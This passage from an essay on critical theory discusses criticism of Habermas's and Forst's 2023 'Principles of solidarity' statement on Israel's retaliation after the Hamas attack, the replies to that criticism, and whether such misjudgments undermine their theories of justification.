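Critics have also judged Habermas's and Forst's theories by how they applied them. On 13 November 2023, five weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, they signed the statement *Principles of solidarity* (Deitelhoff, Forst and colleagues, 2023) with the political scientist Nicole Deitelhoff and the legal scholar Klaus Günther. The four called Israel's retaliation justified in principle and said that proportionality, avoiding civilian casualties and the prospect of future peace must guide it. They added that standards of judgement "slip completely" when people attribute genocidal intentions to Israel's actions. They also condemned antisemitism in Germany and said that rights to freedom, physical safety and protection from racist defamation apply equally to all.

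In an open letter in the Guardian on 22 November, a group of academics objected that the signatories had not adequately extended their concern for human dignity to Palestinian civilians. Three days later, Forst (2023) answered in *Jenseits von schwarz und weiß* that the statement did express concern for Palestinians, that its principles belonged to international humanitarian law, and that nobody had wanted to use authority to end the debate about genocide.

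The dispute returned after Habermas died in March 2026. Nancy Fraser wrote that he had first lit her path as a critical theorist, but that his light seemed to go out with his stance on Gaza. A critic in Historical Materialism extended the criticism of the statement to Forst's theory of justification. In *Habermas’s Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy* (2026), the political theorist Peter Verovšek shares the disappointment but rejects the inference from the statement to the theory. He finds parts of the statement reasonable, given the threats to Jews in Germany at the time. He thinks that Habermas, like many West Germans of his generation, shielded Israel from the scrutiny that his own universalism required.

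If the critics are right about the statement, people who have spent their lives defending everyone's right to reasons can still give some people's claims too little weight. That supports Allen's call for humility and is a good argument against letting philosophers speak for people who could speak for themselves. It does not show that (D) or the right to justification is false, just as a judge's unfair ruling does not show that the law she misapplied is unjust. A long record of such errors, all favouring the same kinds of people, would be more damaging because it would suggest that the principles give too little guidance. But critics who say that the signatories owed Palestinians equal concern themselves rely on the equal standing of persons.
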